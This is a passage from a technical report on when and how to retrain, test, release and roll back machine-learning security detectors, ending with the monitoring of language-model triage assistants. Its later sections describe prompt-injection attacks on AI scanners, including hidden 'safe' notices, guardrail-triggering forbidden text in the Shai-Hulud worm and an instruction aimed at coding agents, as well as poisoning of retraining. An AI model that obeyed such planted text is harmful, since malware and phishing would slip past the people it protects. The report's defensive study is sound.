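| Never retrain | 82.5% | All |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | About 69% |
| Clustering | 94.8% | About 58% |
| One-class support vector machine | 94.9% | About 65% |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | None |

Using the drift tests therefore lowered accuracy by two or three points and avoided more than half of the retrains. An earlier study of the clustering method, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025), also found accuracy generally within 1% of that of constant retraining.

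In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations on artificial data, network intrusion records and loan default records. Each simulation allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrains, and each new model took effect after a delay. A schedule spread the permitted retrains evenly. An error-based trigger used one whenever the recent error rate passed a limit, and a drift-based trigger used one whenever ADWIN detected a change in the model's errors. The next table shows accuracy after drift began in the artificial data, for models that were not updated between retrains.

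| Trigger | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did clearly better under sudden and gradual drift. The error limit did better when the data switched back and forth between two states, but the difference could be due to chance. On the network-intrusion data, the schedule averaged 84% across all kinds of drift, compared with 76% for the error limit and 71% for ADWIN.

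When the model also updated itself after every item, Dasari found no difference between retraining policies large enough to matter in practice, in 54 comparisons across the three datasets. On the network data, all three triggers reached about 96%, and so did never retraining. With frozen models, 44 of the 54 comparisons showed a difference large enough to matter.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as a schedule.

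| Feature | Berruz Chungata and colleagues | Dasari |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on retrains | None | 5, 10 or 20 |
| Schedule | Every batch of 50 samples | Evenly spaced within the limit |
| Data used by the drift tests | Inputs | The model's errors |
| Delay before a new model takes effect | None | 11 to 520 items in the main tests |
| Labels | Immediate | Immediate |

Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared the drift tests with retraining on every batch. Retraining on every third batch would also have avoided about two-thirds of the retrains and might have been just as accurate, but they didn't test it. Their results show that many of the retrains were unnecessary, but not that a drift test is the best way to choose which to skip. Dasari gave every trigger the same allowance, which is closer to the choice a team with a fixed budget faces.

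Under a fixed budget, a false alarm uses up a retrain that the team may need later. When new models took effect quickly, the error limit used its whole allowance before the drift began. ADWIN, by contrast, used only about 30% of its allowance under gradual drift, because errors rose too slowly to produce a clear difference between old and new data.

Delays can also leave part of the retraining allowance unused. An allowance of 20 retrains over 10,000 items means one every 500 items. When each retrain took 520 items to complete, the next could not start on time, so only about ten took place. A vendor that plans weekly retrains but needs eight days for each one would end up retraining every two weeks. However, long delays raised the error limit's accuracy under sudden drift from 49% to 72%, because they stopped it from using up its allowance on false alarms.

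The error limit was also likely to cause false alarms. Dasari triggered a retrain when the error rate over the last 200 items passed 27%, while the normal rate was about 24%. Chance alone would typically move a 200-item average by about three points, so the error rate could easily pass the limit without any drift. The result is better evidence against a limit so close to the normal rate than against error-based triggers in general. A cumulative-sum rule might have done better, but Dasari didn't test one.

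### How far to trust each study

The malware experiments included no harmless programs, so they don't show how well drift tests would work as triggers for retraining a malware scanner. The tests may be less reliable for that purpose, because Kalný and colleagues found, as described earlier, that signs of drift followed changes in accuracy much less closely when models had to separate malware from harmless files.

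Berruz Chungata and colleagues also chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the test samples. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and describe the results as an upper bound. They argue that the comparison between policies is still fair because they tuned every model the same way. But when they retrained on every batch, they tested each model only on the batch they had tuned it for, while a model they never retrained had this advantage only on its first batch. The comparison therefore exaggerates the benefit of retraining, and may also make the drift tests look slightly worse than they should against constant retraining. The drift tests had a separate advantage, because their settings came from the best trade-offs over the whole period, which a team could identify only afterwards.

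Dasari used a simple linear model, so the results may not apply to large neural networks. The network data came from real traffic, but the drift was artificial. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 29%, worse than tossing a coin, which suggests a harsher change than most security teams would face. Each real dataset had only three versions, too few for reliable statistical tests. The study is one person's work, though the code and the results of every run are public.

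Both studies assumed that correct labels arrive immediately. This assumption matters most for the finding that retraining hardly helps a model that updates itself after every item, because each update used a correct label. In real use, that label may arrive weeks later or never. Such a model would also learn from wrong or poisoned labels before anyone could inspect them.

Still, the fixed-budget results make a schedule a sensible default for a detector that stays frozen between releases. Dasari suggests combining a schedule with extra retrains after drift alarms, but did not test this. A vendor with a budget of 12 retrains a year might schedule eight, one every six or seven weeks, and keep four for drift alarms. Measuring accuracy before using one of those four would also be sensible, because in a set of fraud data that Dasari rejected for the main study, 190 of 428 features had changed significantly,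 yet accuracy did not consistently fall.

### When labels are scarce

For many security teams, the supply of labels limits retraining more than the cost of computing does. If analysts can label 100 files a week and a useful update needs 400 new labels, the team can retrain at most once every four weeks, whatever triggers the retraining. At half an hour per file, those 400 labels would take 200 hours.

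The team then has to decide which files to label. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) cites *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) for the finding that a malware detector's performance dropped from 99% to 76% within six months. Chen and colleagues built on CADE, the distance-based method described earlier, and trained their model to separate drifting samples from stable ones. This can help analysts spend their time on unfamiliar files instead of copies of familiar ones.

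But a team that labels only unfamiliar files can't estimate the detector's overall accuracy, because those files don't represent everything the detector receives. The team also needs to test on files kept out of training, since a model usually does well on files it has learned from. A team labelling 400 files might choose 300 unfamiliar ones for training and pick 100 at random from all incoming files for testing.

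*FARM* is a method for getting some benefit from a small number of samples before a full retrain. It assigns Windows malware to families and works as follows:

1. As in CADE, a neural network places files from the same family close together.
2. If a file is too far from every known family, the system stores it for later.
3. When at least ten stored files form a tight group, the system uses their average position as a prototype of a possible new family.
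4. The system assigns later files to the new family if they are closest to this prototype. The neural network itself does not change.
5. After collecting 100 samples of the new family, the system retrains the network on them together with the original data.

Guldemir and colleagues tested this on eight families that were absent from the training data. The prototypes gave an average F1 score of 0.85, and retraining raised it to 0.94. The gain varied widely between families. The score for vobfus rose from about 0.6 to 0.99, but the score for virut did not improve.

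The 100-sample rule takes longer to trigger a retrain for rarer families. If five samples arrive a day, the prototype is ready after two days and the retrain starts after 20. If one arrives a week, the retrain starts after almost two years. Targeted attacks may never produce 100 samples. Guldemir and colleagues present 100 samples as a cautious choice that others can adjust.

The method can only collect samples that it flags as new. It flagged 84% of files from the unseen families, but only 20% of those from vobfus, which resembles two families in the network's training data. The system also relies on the prototype's decisions to collect its 100 samples, so an early mistake could carry over into the retrained model. Every file in the test was malware, but in real use a new release of a harmless program could also form a tight group, so an analyst would have to examine the group before treating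 it as a malware family.

### How an attacker might provoke or avoid a retrain

When incoming data can trigger retraining, outsiders have some influence over when a model changes. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) warned that most drift tests treat drift as unrelated to the detector in use, but an attacker may first study that detector and then try to hide the change from the test.

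An attacker might provoke a retrain to get poisoned data into the model sooner. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how false drift could lead a model to adapt to data the attacker supplied, and how poisoned data could interfere with adaptation to a real change. Even if the data did not harm the model, repeated false alarms could use up a limited retraining budget, as the error limit did in Dasari's simulations, which had no attacker.

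Other attackers would prefer the model to stay as it is, because their attacks already get past it. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data streams can drift in ways that commonly used tests do not detect. A team that retrained only after a drift alarm might therefore keep an outdated model for a long time. An error-based trigger could also fail if nobody labelled the missed attacks.

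Automatic retraining increases the risk, because nobody examines the data between the alarm and the new model. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), which studies how operators decide whether to replace a network intrusion detector, points out that someone who can influence the alarms or the training data could steer the choice of model. Its experiments assumed that the alarms, training data and test data had not been tampered with, so they don't show how likely this is to succeed. None of these works reports such an attack on a security product in use.

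To make it harder for attackers to manipulate retraining, the team can set a minimum time between retrains, so that false alarms don't cause constant updates, and a maximum, so that the model is still retrained if no alarm is raised. It can also have an analyst check the data that caused an alarm for signs of poisoning before adding it to the training set.

### When a smaller change is better

It makes sense to check the telemetry and labels before retraining, because sometimes the problem is in the data rather than the model. For example, when Sophos's Excel scans failed because many incoming files were malformed, a new model trained on the same faulty data would probably have been no better.

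If the data are sound, the next step is to check whether changing the threshold would be enough. Suppose an email filter with a threshold of 0.80 missed 50 phishing emails in a week, and 40 of them scored between 0.70 and 0.80. If only 200 harmless emails scored in that range, lowering the threshold to 0.70 would have caught those 40 but also raised 200 false alerts. Many companies would accept that, and an administrator could make the change in minutes.

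If most of the missed emails had scored below 0.10, along with nearly all the harmless mail, no threshold would have separated the two, and the filter would need retraining or new features. The team can check for this by plotting the detection rate and false-positive rate at every threshold, using recent labelled data. If any point on the curve is acceptable, the team can move the threshold there; otherwise, it needs a better model.

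Another reason to move the threshold is a change in the cost of errors, such as when a company starts handling much larger payments. Retraining on the same kind of data would not help much.

A rule is better than retraining when the problem is narrow and easy to describe. If a campaign uses one malicious web address, the operator can block it without waiting for enough examples to retrain the model. If the detector keeps flagging one legitimate program, the operator can allow that program by checking its publisher's digital signature. The rule should be as specific as possible, since an exception for a whole folder or website would also let through any malware placed there.

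Rules bring their own risks, as Microsoft's week-long failure in February 2026 showed. They also go out of date, and a long list of old exceptions can give attackers many ways past the detector. An expiry date on each rule forces the team to decide whether the rule is still needed. The team should also keep scoring the items that rules block or allow with the model. Otherwise it may think the model has recovered when a rule is correcting the model's errors, and cancel a retrain that is still needed.

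## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an updated model

A retrained detector may be more accurate on average and still miss attacks that the current version catches, or block a supplier whose mail always got through before. The team therefore tests each retrained version before release. Starting with quick checks on stored data makes sense, so that most faulty versions fail before they can affect users.

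### Checking the data

The team first compares the candidate model's training data with the current version's, checking the number of items, the share labelled malicious, the list of features, and the number of blanks and duplicates. If the team finds a large difference or signs of poisoning that it cannot explain, it should not release the candidate.

The lack of such a check contributed to an outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare uses a model to estimate whether each web request comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file listing its features, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends to its whole network. A change in database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 features, but the faulty file exceeded the software's limit of 200 and crashed it. Many websites that rely on Cloudflare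 showed error pages for about three hours. An older version of the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. Rejecting any file with a sudden jump in the number of features would have prevented both problems.

### Looking for new mistakes on old items

A fixed regression set is a collection of labelled items that the team runs through every candidate. The name comes from software testing, where a regression is a fault that an update introduces. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, use a measure called the negative flip rate:

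negative flip rate = items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / all items in the set.

The positive flip rate measures, in the same way, the old version's mistakes that the new version corrects. Accuracy changes by the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so it can rise even when the new version makes many new mistakes.

In *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, Krisiloff (2019) describes training a malware classifier at the security company FireEye on files from January to August 2017, then retraining it after adding the files it had misclassified in September and October. On files from November and December, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the retrained model made 246 errors that the original had not made. The test covered roughly 200,000 files, so the update must have corrected about 700 errors. The update was worthwhile overall, but not for a customer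 affected by one of the new errors.

Ghiani and colleagues measured the same effect on 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, updating their models every three months. When a small neural network learned only from the newest apps, each update made it miss an average of 3.2% of the malware that it had previously caught or would be tested on again. Retraining on all the apps so far reduced the figure to 1.2%. With a simpler model and a different update method, the figure was 6.4%.

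All three figures are the share of malware in the test sets that went from caught to missed. Since even full retraining produced some negative flips, a team that allowed none in a large regression set would hardly ever release an update. It could instead keep a short list of items that every candidate must classify correctly, such as widely used business programs and malware that has already harmed customers. For the rest of the set, it could block a candidate with clearly more negative flips than previous updates.

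Developers can also penalise a model during training for changing answers that were already correct. This roughly halved the negative flips in Ghiani and colleagues' tests, but sometimes the model also missed more malware. On a second set of apps, it cut one model's negative flip rate from 2.9% to 1.75% and reduced false alarms, but the overall detection rate fell from 85% to 81%.

Old malware belongs in the regression set. *MADAR* (2025) describes how a model updated only with new samples can lose its ability to detect older malware, which attackers can then reuse, sometimes with small changes.

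The team must also keep the regression set out of training. Arun and Arnaldo (2019), in *Shooting the moving target*, describe a platform from the security company PatternEx with 27 "golden datasets" of attacks and ordinary activity. New examples from analysts automatically triggered retraining on these datasets, so the datasets could not also serve as an independent test.

### Testing on recent data

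A candidate model can do well on old items and still miss recent attacks, so the team compares it with the current version on the newest reliably labelled items, all more recent than the candidate's training data. Both versions need thresholds that give the same false-positive rate. Otherwise, the candidate may catch more attacks only because it raises more alerts.

Suppose the candidate corrects 60 of the current version's errors and makes 40 new ones. If the versions were equally good, each changed verdict would be as likely to be a correction as a new error. The z-score is then

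(60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2,

which is only just outside the usual range of chance. If the gain is smaller than that, the team should hold the release and collect more labels, unless it has another reason to change the model.

Keeping the newest items for testing leaves the most important examples out of the training data. The team can add them after the test and retrain, but this produces a different model, so the team needs to repeat at least the regression tests.

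### Testing resistance to evasion

Ordinary test data may contain few files altered to fool the model, so resistance to evasion needs a separate test. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a Windows malware detector designed to adapt to drift. They retrained it each month with 500 new labelled files and tested it on the next month's files, from August to December 2024.

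They used two classes of attack. The first requires full access to the model and has a weaker and a stronger form. The second requires only the model's scores. The table gives the share of previously detected malware that evaded each version, averaged over the five months and three false-positive rates.

| Version | Full access, weaker | Full access, stronger | Scores only | Detection rate on unaltered malware |
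|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Trained against the weaker full-access attack | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Trained against the scores-only attack | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Each defence worked well against the attack it was trained on but gave no useful protection against the other class of attack. Training against the stronger full-access attack reduced its success rate to 12.1%, but the detection rate on unaltered malware fell to 57.5%. A more extensive defence against the scores-only attack reduced evasion to 3.2% but lowered the detection rate to 31.3%.

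The full-access attack's 100% figures don't show that criminals could evade the detector every time, because the attack changed the numbers that the model reads without producing a working program, and few criminals would have complete access to a vendor's model. The scores-only attack altered real programs, so its lower success rate is more relevant to everyday use. That rate may still be too low for malware in general, because the researchers attacked only files that all nine versions in the study had detected, which were the easiest to recognise.

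The scores-only attack's success rate against the undefended detector also varied from month to month, averaging 12.9% with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. Some of this variation probably came from differences in the malware, but it makes last month's result a poor substitute for testing this month's model. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in image classifiers, where newer models that were more robust on average still failed on some altered images that older models had withstood.

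Each retrained model needs its own robustness tests, with a separate result for each class of attack. A clear rise in evasion for any realistic class should stop the release, even if average robustness has improved.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the candidate version scores live data while the current version still makes the decisions. Analysts can then examine the items the two versions disagree on. *Deployment of Machine Learning Models for Discernment of Threats* (2017), a patent in RPX's database, covers this kind of process for files. If two versions disagree on 1,000 messages a day, checking 100 of them at random would give a fair idea of whether the changes are mostly corrections or new mistakes.

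Shadow running can also reveal a change in the scale of scores. In the earlier example, about 200 files a day scored between 0.75 and 0.80, just below the threshold. If the candidate ranks files better but scores them all 0.05 higher, those 200 files will trigger alerts. Sift's *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* describes this problem in fraud detection, where customers act at fixed score thresholds and a more accurate model can disrupt their work. Other rules may depend on the scores too. In Krisiloff's example, a system raises an alert about a web address that scores above 0.9, or above 0.5 if the address is also on a blocklist. Both limits may need adjusting after an update.

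The team should stop the release if the candidate would produce more alerts than analysts can handle, if most of its disagreements with the current model are new mistakes, or if scoring takes too long. But shadow running can't show how users will react, because the candidate doesn't block anything yet. Shadow running may also miss software faults if the candidate runs on the vendor's servers and the final version will run on customers' computers.

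### Staged release

In a staged release, the vendor gives the new version to a small share of users first and extends it to more only if no problem appears. CrowdStrike's outage in July 2024 shows why detection rules need staged release as much as models do. A content and software fault, not model drift, caused the outage. The faulty update contained behavioural rules, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from its AI models.

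CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one new rule required 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. Earlier rules and tests had accepted any value for the 21st input, so they did not expose the mismatch. The tool that validated new rules also checked them as if all 21 inputs would be available.

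According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. It already released new versions of its main software, including the AI models, in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The rule updates did not go through the same stages. A small first stage would probably have revealed the fault quickly, because the crash came the next time Windows sent the software a relevant notification.

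CrowdStrike has since added stages to its release of rule updates, with a waiting period after each stage. It watches for crashes, slow computers and surges in false positives, any of which can lead to a rollback.

A model that wrongly blocks a few senders is much harder to notice than one that crashes. Suppose the first stage of an email filter's release covers 10,000 legitimate messages, and the filter normally has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The team expects about 10 false positives. One sender supplies 10 of the messages, and the new model blocks half of them. The total rises to about 15, but a total at least that high would occur by chance in about 8% of stages.

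Counting false alerts per sender reveals the fault immediately. At the normal rate, the team would expect 0.01 false alerts among this sender's 10 messages, but it finds five. The team could stop the release whenever any sender has two or more blocked messages. If 1,000 senders each supplied 10 messages, chance alone would trigger that rule in about 4% of stages. Raising the threshold to three blocked messages would make chance alarms very rare, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, since copies of one newsletter will probably get the same verdict, so it helps to check whether the current version also blocks those messages.

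The first stage of the release gives much less information about missed attacks, because it will contain few attacks and the ones that get through will not be labelled. Seeded tests with imitation attacks can fill some of this gap, and the release should stop if the number caught falls sharply.

### How long each stage should last

Staging delays protection against new attacks. Suppose a new model would catch 45 more attacks a day than the current one, and the vendor gives it to 1% of users on the first day, 10% on the second, 50% on the third and everyone on the fourth. If attacks are spread evenly among users, the delay lets through

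45 × (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50) ≈ 108 attacks.

With one-hour stages, the figure would be four or five. An hour is long enough to reveal most crashes and large surges in alerts, but not a fault that affects only weekly payroll emails. A vendor facing an urgent threat can therefore shorten the stages without skipping them, and keep checking for slower faults after everyone has the new version.

Cloudflare reached a similar view after a second outage, on 5 December 2025, which affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). Both outages followed changes that spread across the network almost instantly. Cloudflare had valued this speed because attackers change tactics quickly, but concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary". It decided to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software, and announced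 in *Code Orange* (2026) that the work was complete.

### When rolling back reopens a gap

A rollback is quick only if the team has prepared for it. Cloudflare's software release system requires each team to define in advance how it will recognise a failed release and what it will do next. A team updating an AI model also needs to keep the old model together with its threshold, feature-extraction software and lists of exceptions, because restoring the model alone could create a combination that nobody has tested.

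Rolling back reopens an old gap if the new version was the only protection against some attack. Suppose a company updates its filter because of a phishing campaign that sends it 100 messages a day. The old version catches 10 of them and the new one catches 90, but the new one also blocks invoices from a supplier. A full rollback would let the invoices through, along with 80 more phishing messages a day. An exception for only the supplier's authenticated mail would let the invoices through at less risk. If the new version blocks hundreds of legitimate senders, a rollback may be the better choice, with a temporary rule against the campaign. If the new version crashes computers, the company has to withdraw it and block the phishing some other way.

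A rollback also doesn't reverse what the faulty version has already done. Microsoft's return to an earlier email model in 2025 corrected later verdicts, but messages already in junk folders would need to be corrected separately. IBTimes UK reported that during the February 2026 quarantines, a fault in the unblocking process delayed the release of legitimate mail. CrowdStrike did not report that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online until 29 July, ten days after it withdrew its update.

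After a rollback, the team should release the items that the faulty version wrongly blocked and rescan those it let through. It should also mark that version's verdicts in the records so that the next model isn't trained on them.

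## Monitoring security tools built on language models

Release checks work only if the operator knows that a model is about to change. Many triage assistants send their cases to a language model run by another company, which can alter or withdraw it at any time. Google withdrew a version of Gemini while Saul and colleagues were using it in an experiment on Trident, their malware-detection system, so they had to continue with a newer one.

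Language models' answers vary, so a tool may close an alert on one run and leave the same alert open on the next. Attackers can also put text addressed to the model in the emails, files and logs that the tool inspects, a technique known as prompt injection. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) explains that this can work because the model receives its instructions and the suspect file as one continuous text, with no dependable way to tell where one ends and the other starts.

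Even ordinary program output can contain instructions aimed at a language model. In *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, Jacobs describes how the developer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added a destructive instruction for AI coding agents to its output and hid it from people watching the screen. The user who discovered it reported that Anthropic's Claude had noticed the instruction and ignored it. The developer was protesting against AI, but the logs that a triage assistant reads could contain similar instructions.

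### Attempts to influence AI analysis in 2025 and 2026

The simplest attempts to evade these tools ask the language model to report that a file is harmless. In June 2025, somebody uploaded to VirusTotal a half-finished malicious program that contained such a request. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a test of the program on two OpenAI models, both of which ignored the request and continued the analysis.

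Later that year Koi Security found a false assurance of safety in a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Koi's scanner looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools, and it flagged the package because of this text. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package dated from February 2024, had 18,988 downloads and was still available in December 2025. The download count doesn't show that the text fooled a scanner, since many people install packages without scanning them.

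Phishing emails have carried similar requests. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes a campaign from August 2025 but does not report whether it worked. In September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice contained hidden instructions to classify it as harmless. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the security company StrongestLayer said the email got past AI scanners. This is the clearest claim of success among these cases, but StrongestLayer sells protection against such emails. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report another campaign, which aimed to steal passwords. They say almost all the prompt injection they see in real attacks is meant to get a harmless verdict from a security tool.

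Some attackers try to influence the verdict without including any instructions in the email. Sublime Security describes a fake cloud-storage renewal notice containing hidden text from ordinary marketing, which could make the message look like advertising. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text, though this technique also targets older filters. A researcher told IT Brew "We did not see it work" after seeing a few dozen cases in one week.

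In June 2026 attackers tried to stop scanners from reaching a verdict. The Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through software packages, put text resembling a request for forbidden weapons information at the start of some files. AI companies use safety filters, called guardrails, to block such requests. If the guardrail stops the analysis and the scanner treats the missing answer as "nothing found", the malicious file gets through. ESET, an antivirus company, found the same trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine, but doesn't say whether it worked.

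Several security companies, including Zscaler in *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, reported this trick in the worm's campaign. SC Media relays a count of 473 affected package files from related attacks, but that figure covers the whole campaign and doesn't measure how many files escaped an AI scanner. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Socket as saying that the text could disrupt simple scanners that rely on a language model first, but that conventional static and behavioural checks would still work.

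### What happened when companies tested the text

Cohen's company, JFrog, gave one of the worm's files to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis no matter how the researchers supplied the file. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a guardrail blocked Gemini's response when the researchers used the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a Qwen model on a local computer found the malicious code. Cohen says the blocked models had begun to describe the danger before the guardrail stopped them.

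This is good evidence that the text could stop some tools from reporting malware. It doesn't show that any customer installed the worm as a result. It also can't show how often the text works, because it covers a single file and the number of repeat runs isn't stated.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a larger test. In March 2026, the company found scripts on its platform with thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. It then added similar notices to 100 scripts it knew were malicious or abusive, and sent them to seven models in a total of 18,400 requests. A few notices reduced one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. A very large number usually made the models more likely to flag the scripts, and another cheaper model's detection rate rose to 91%.

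Script size affected detection more than the notices did. The models caught nearly all the small malicious scripts but only 12–18% of the largest ones, which contained a little harmful code and a lot of ordinary code. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 scripts that were too long for the models.

The language of the notices also affected the results. One model flagged a higher share of scripts, by 14 percentage points, when the notices were in Russian. Every script in the test was malicious, so the extra flags were correct. The same tendency might cause more false alarms for Russian-speaking developers, but the test couldn't measure this without harmless scripts.

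Some of the most capable models returned malformed answers or refusals when the scripts contained a huge number of notices. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it compared detection at different densities of notices, but an operator can't ignore them because a deployed tool must still decide how to handle the file.

### Replaying the same cases after every change

Regression sets work for triage assistants too, provided the operator reruns them whenever the model, its instructions or its connected tools change. A useful set includes confirmed attacks, harmless alerts that once caused trouble, very long files and text addressed to the model. The operator should keep these cases out of the assistant's memory, because the assistant may otherwise retrieve a saved answer instead of analysing the case.

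Each case needs a copy of the records the assistant would look up, because the original logs may have expired by the next replay. Replaying cases with these copies can't reveal a fault in a new search tool, so the operator also has to test tool changes on a working system. A new version that passes can then go through shadow running and staged release like any other update.

A replay should access the model the same way the live tool does, since Gemini's chatbot and programming interface gave different results in JFrog's test. It also makes sense to replay the cases on a schedule, because Cohen expects results to shift as companies adjust their guardrails. Fixing the model's version may not prevent these shifts, since the guardrail is a separate system.

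Refusals and malformed answers should be counted separately. When Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 1,000 sandbox reports, half of them from malware, it refused three of the malicious ones as prohibited content. Counting those refusals as malicious raised the detection rate from 96.2% to 96.8%. The effect was small, but these were ordinary malware reports from 2019 and 2020, long before attackers began trying to provoke refusals. A live tool should send every case without a valid answer to another check.

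### Repeating runs to measure consistency

An operator who replays each case only once can miss errors that occur in only some runs. If an assistant wrongly closes a particular attack alert in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have about a 65% chance of revealing it.

The operator also needs to know how much verdicts vary when nothing has changed. If two runs of the current version disagree on 12 of 400 cases, 14 changed verdicts after an update are no cause for concern, but 40 would be, especially if most of them were attacks whose cases the new version closed.

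Running each live case several times can reduce random mistakes. The table assumes that the assistant wrongly closes an attack 10% of the time, that it correctly closes a harmless alert 95% of the time, and that its mistakes on different runs are independent.

| Rule for closing an alert | Attacks wrongly closed | Harmless alerts left open |
|---|---|---|
| One run says harmless | 10% | 5% |
| At least two of three runs say harmless | 2.8% | 0.7% |
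| All three runs say harmless | 0.1% | 14% |

A language model's mistakes often won't be independent from one run to the next. If hidden text in an email misleads the model once, it will probably do so again, and three runs will give the same wrong answer. Checking that repeated runs match therefore can't replace checking accuracy.

### Why agreement with analysts can mislead

Vendors and security teams may judge an assistant by how often it agrees with analysts, but this figure can be high even if the assistant misses many attacks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are attacks. An assistant that catches 25 of them and wrongly escalates 25 harmless alerts agrees with the correct answer 95% of the time, as does one that closes every alert.

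The figure is even less reliable if analysts see the assistant's answer first. Suppose the assistant has closed 1,000 cases, including 50 attacks, and analysts recognise four in five of the attacks they investigate. If they investigate every case, they will find 40 attacks and disagree with the assistant on 4% of cases. If they see its answer first and accept it without investigating in 70% of cases, they will find only 12. The assistant will seem better, with agreement rising from 96% to 98.8%, only because analysts investigated fewer cases.

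In a blind review, analysts decide without seeing the assistant's answer:

1. The team picks closed cases at random and mixes in some that the assistant left open, so that analysts can't guess its answer.
2. It removes the assistant's verdict and summary, along with any change the assistant made to the case.
3. An analyst investigates each case and records a verdict.
4. Where the analyst and the assistant disagree, a second analyst decides without knowing which verdict came from which.
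5. The team reopens any attack that the assistant closed and calculates the share of closures that were wrong.

The team can measure how much the assistant influences its reviewers by showing them its answer in a random half of the cases and hiding it in the rest. If analysts find many more wrongly closed cases when the answer is hidden, the agreement figures from everyday work are too high.

Reviewing closed alerts takes much less work than searching for attacks that never triggered an alert. In the example network at release, about 95 of the 1,095 daily alerts were real attacks. If an assistant closed all 1,000 false alerts and ten of the real ones, about one closure in 100 would be a missed attack. A random sample of 100 of these closures would have about a 65% chance of including at least one missed attack. Reviewing the sample at half an hour per alert would take 50 hours, so a small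 team might spread the work over a month.

Published tests can't replace this review. The laboratory test by Tsegai and colleagues used a narrow mix of alerts, and a vendor's figure may come from customers and cases the vendor chose. Microsoft's claim that 90% of user-reported emails are harmless doesn't measure accuracy, since an assistant that closed every report would be right 90% of the time and catch no phishing. An independent test of a deployed assistant would need outsiders to choose the cases, establish the right answers blind and count the attacks the assistant closed as harmless.

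### Recording evidence, actions and memory

When a review finds a wrong closure, the team needs to know what the assistant had in front of it. ESET advises businesses to find out what exactly their AI tools inspect, where the tools sit in the chain of decisions, and what happens when they refuse or can't finish. A useful log for each case contains:

- the version of the model and its instructions;
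- the material the model received, and how much of the original the tool cut off;
- every search the assistant ran, with the results;
- any saved notes from earlier cases that it used;
- its verdict and any action it took.

The team can then compare the assistant's explanation with the evidence. If the explanation cites a normal sign-in history but the log shows no search for sign-ins, the assistant didn't have that evidence. The log can reveal that a verdict is unsupported, but it can't prove why the model reached it.

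Saved notes need closer attention because their errors can spread. Suppose an analyst records that payment requests from a certain supplier are genuine, and criminals later take over the supplier's mailbox. The assistant may use the note to close an alert about a fraudulent request, then save that closure as further evidence that the supplier is safe. If the log lists the notes used for each verdict, the team can delete both notes and reopen every case that relied on them. Replaying some cases with and without saved notes can show which notes change verdicts. Like rules, notes also need an expiry date.

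### Flagging text that addresses the model

Text aimed at an AI analyser is itself a reason for suspicion, as the npm package showed. The tool can use ordinary software to search for such text before the model reads the material. It can also compare the text a person would see in an email with the email's underlying code, which should expose hidden text even when that text contains no instructions.

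But flagging a message doesn't establish what its sender intended. Microsoft (2026) built a signature that looks for invisible characters used to hide prompts in emails. An early version matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft refined the signature, matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026, but the messages were finance-themed phishing that used the characters to evade ordinary filters, not to hide prompts.

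Harmless files can also contain instructions for AI. A software project may include notes for coding assistants, and a security newsletter may quote a malicious prompt. An analyst should therefore examine flagged material, and the team should check all recent closures with flags. These closures shouldn't count towards the random sample, because they probably contain more attacks than ordinary closures.

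### Trident and the effect of drift

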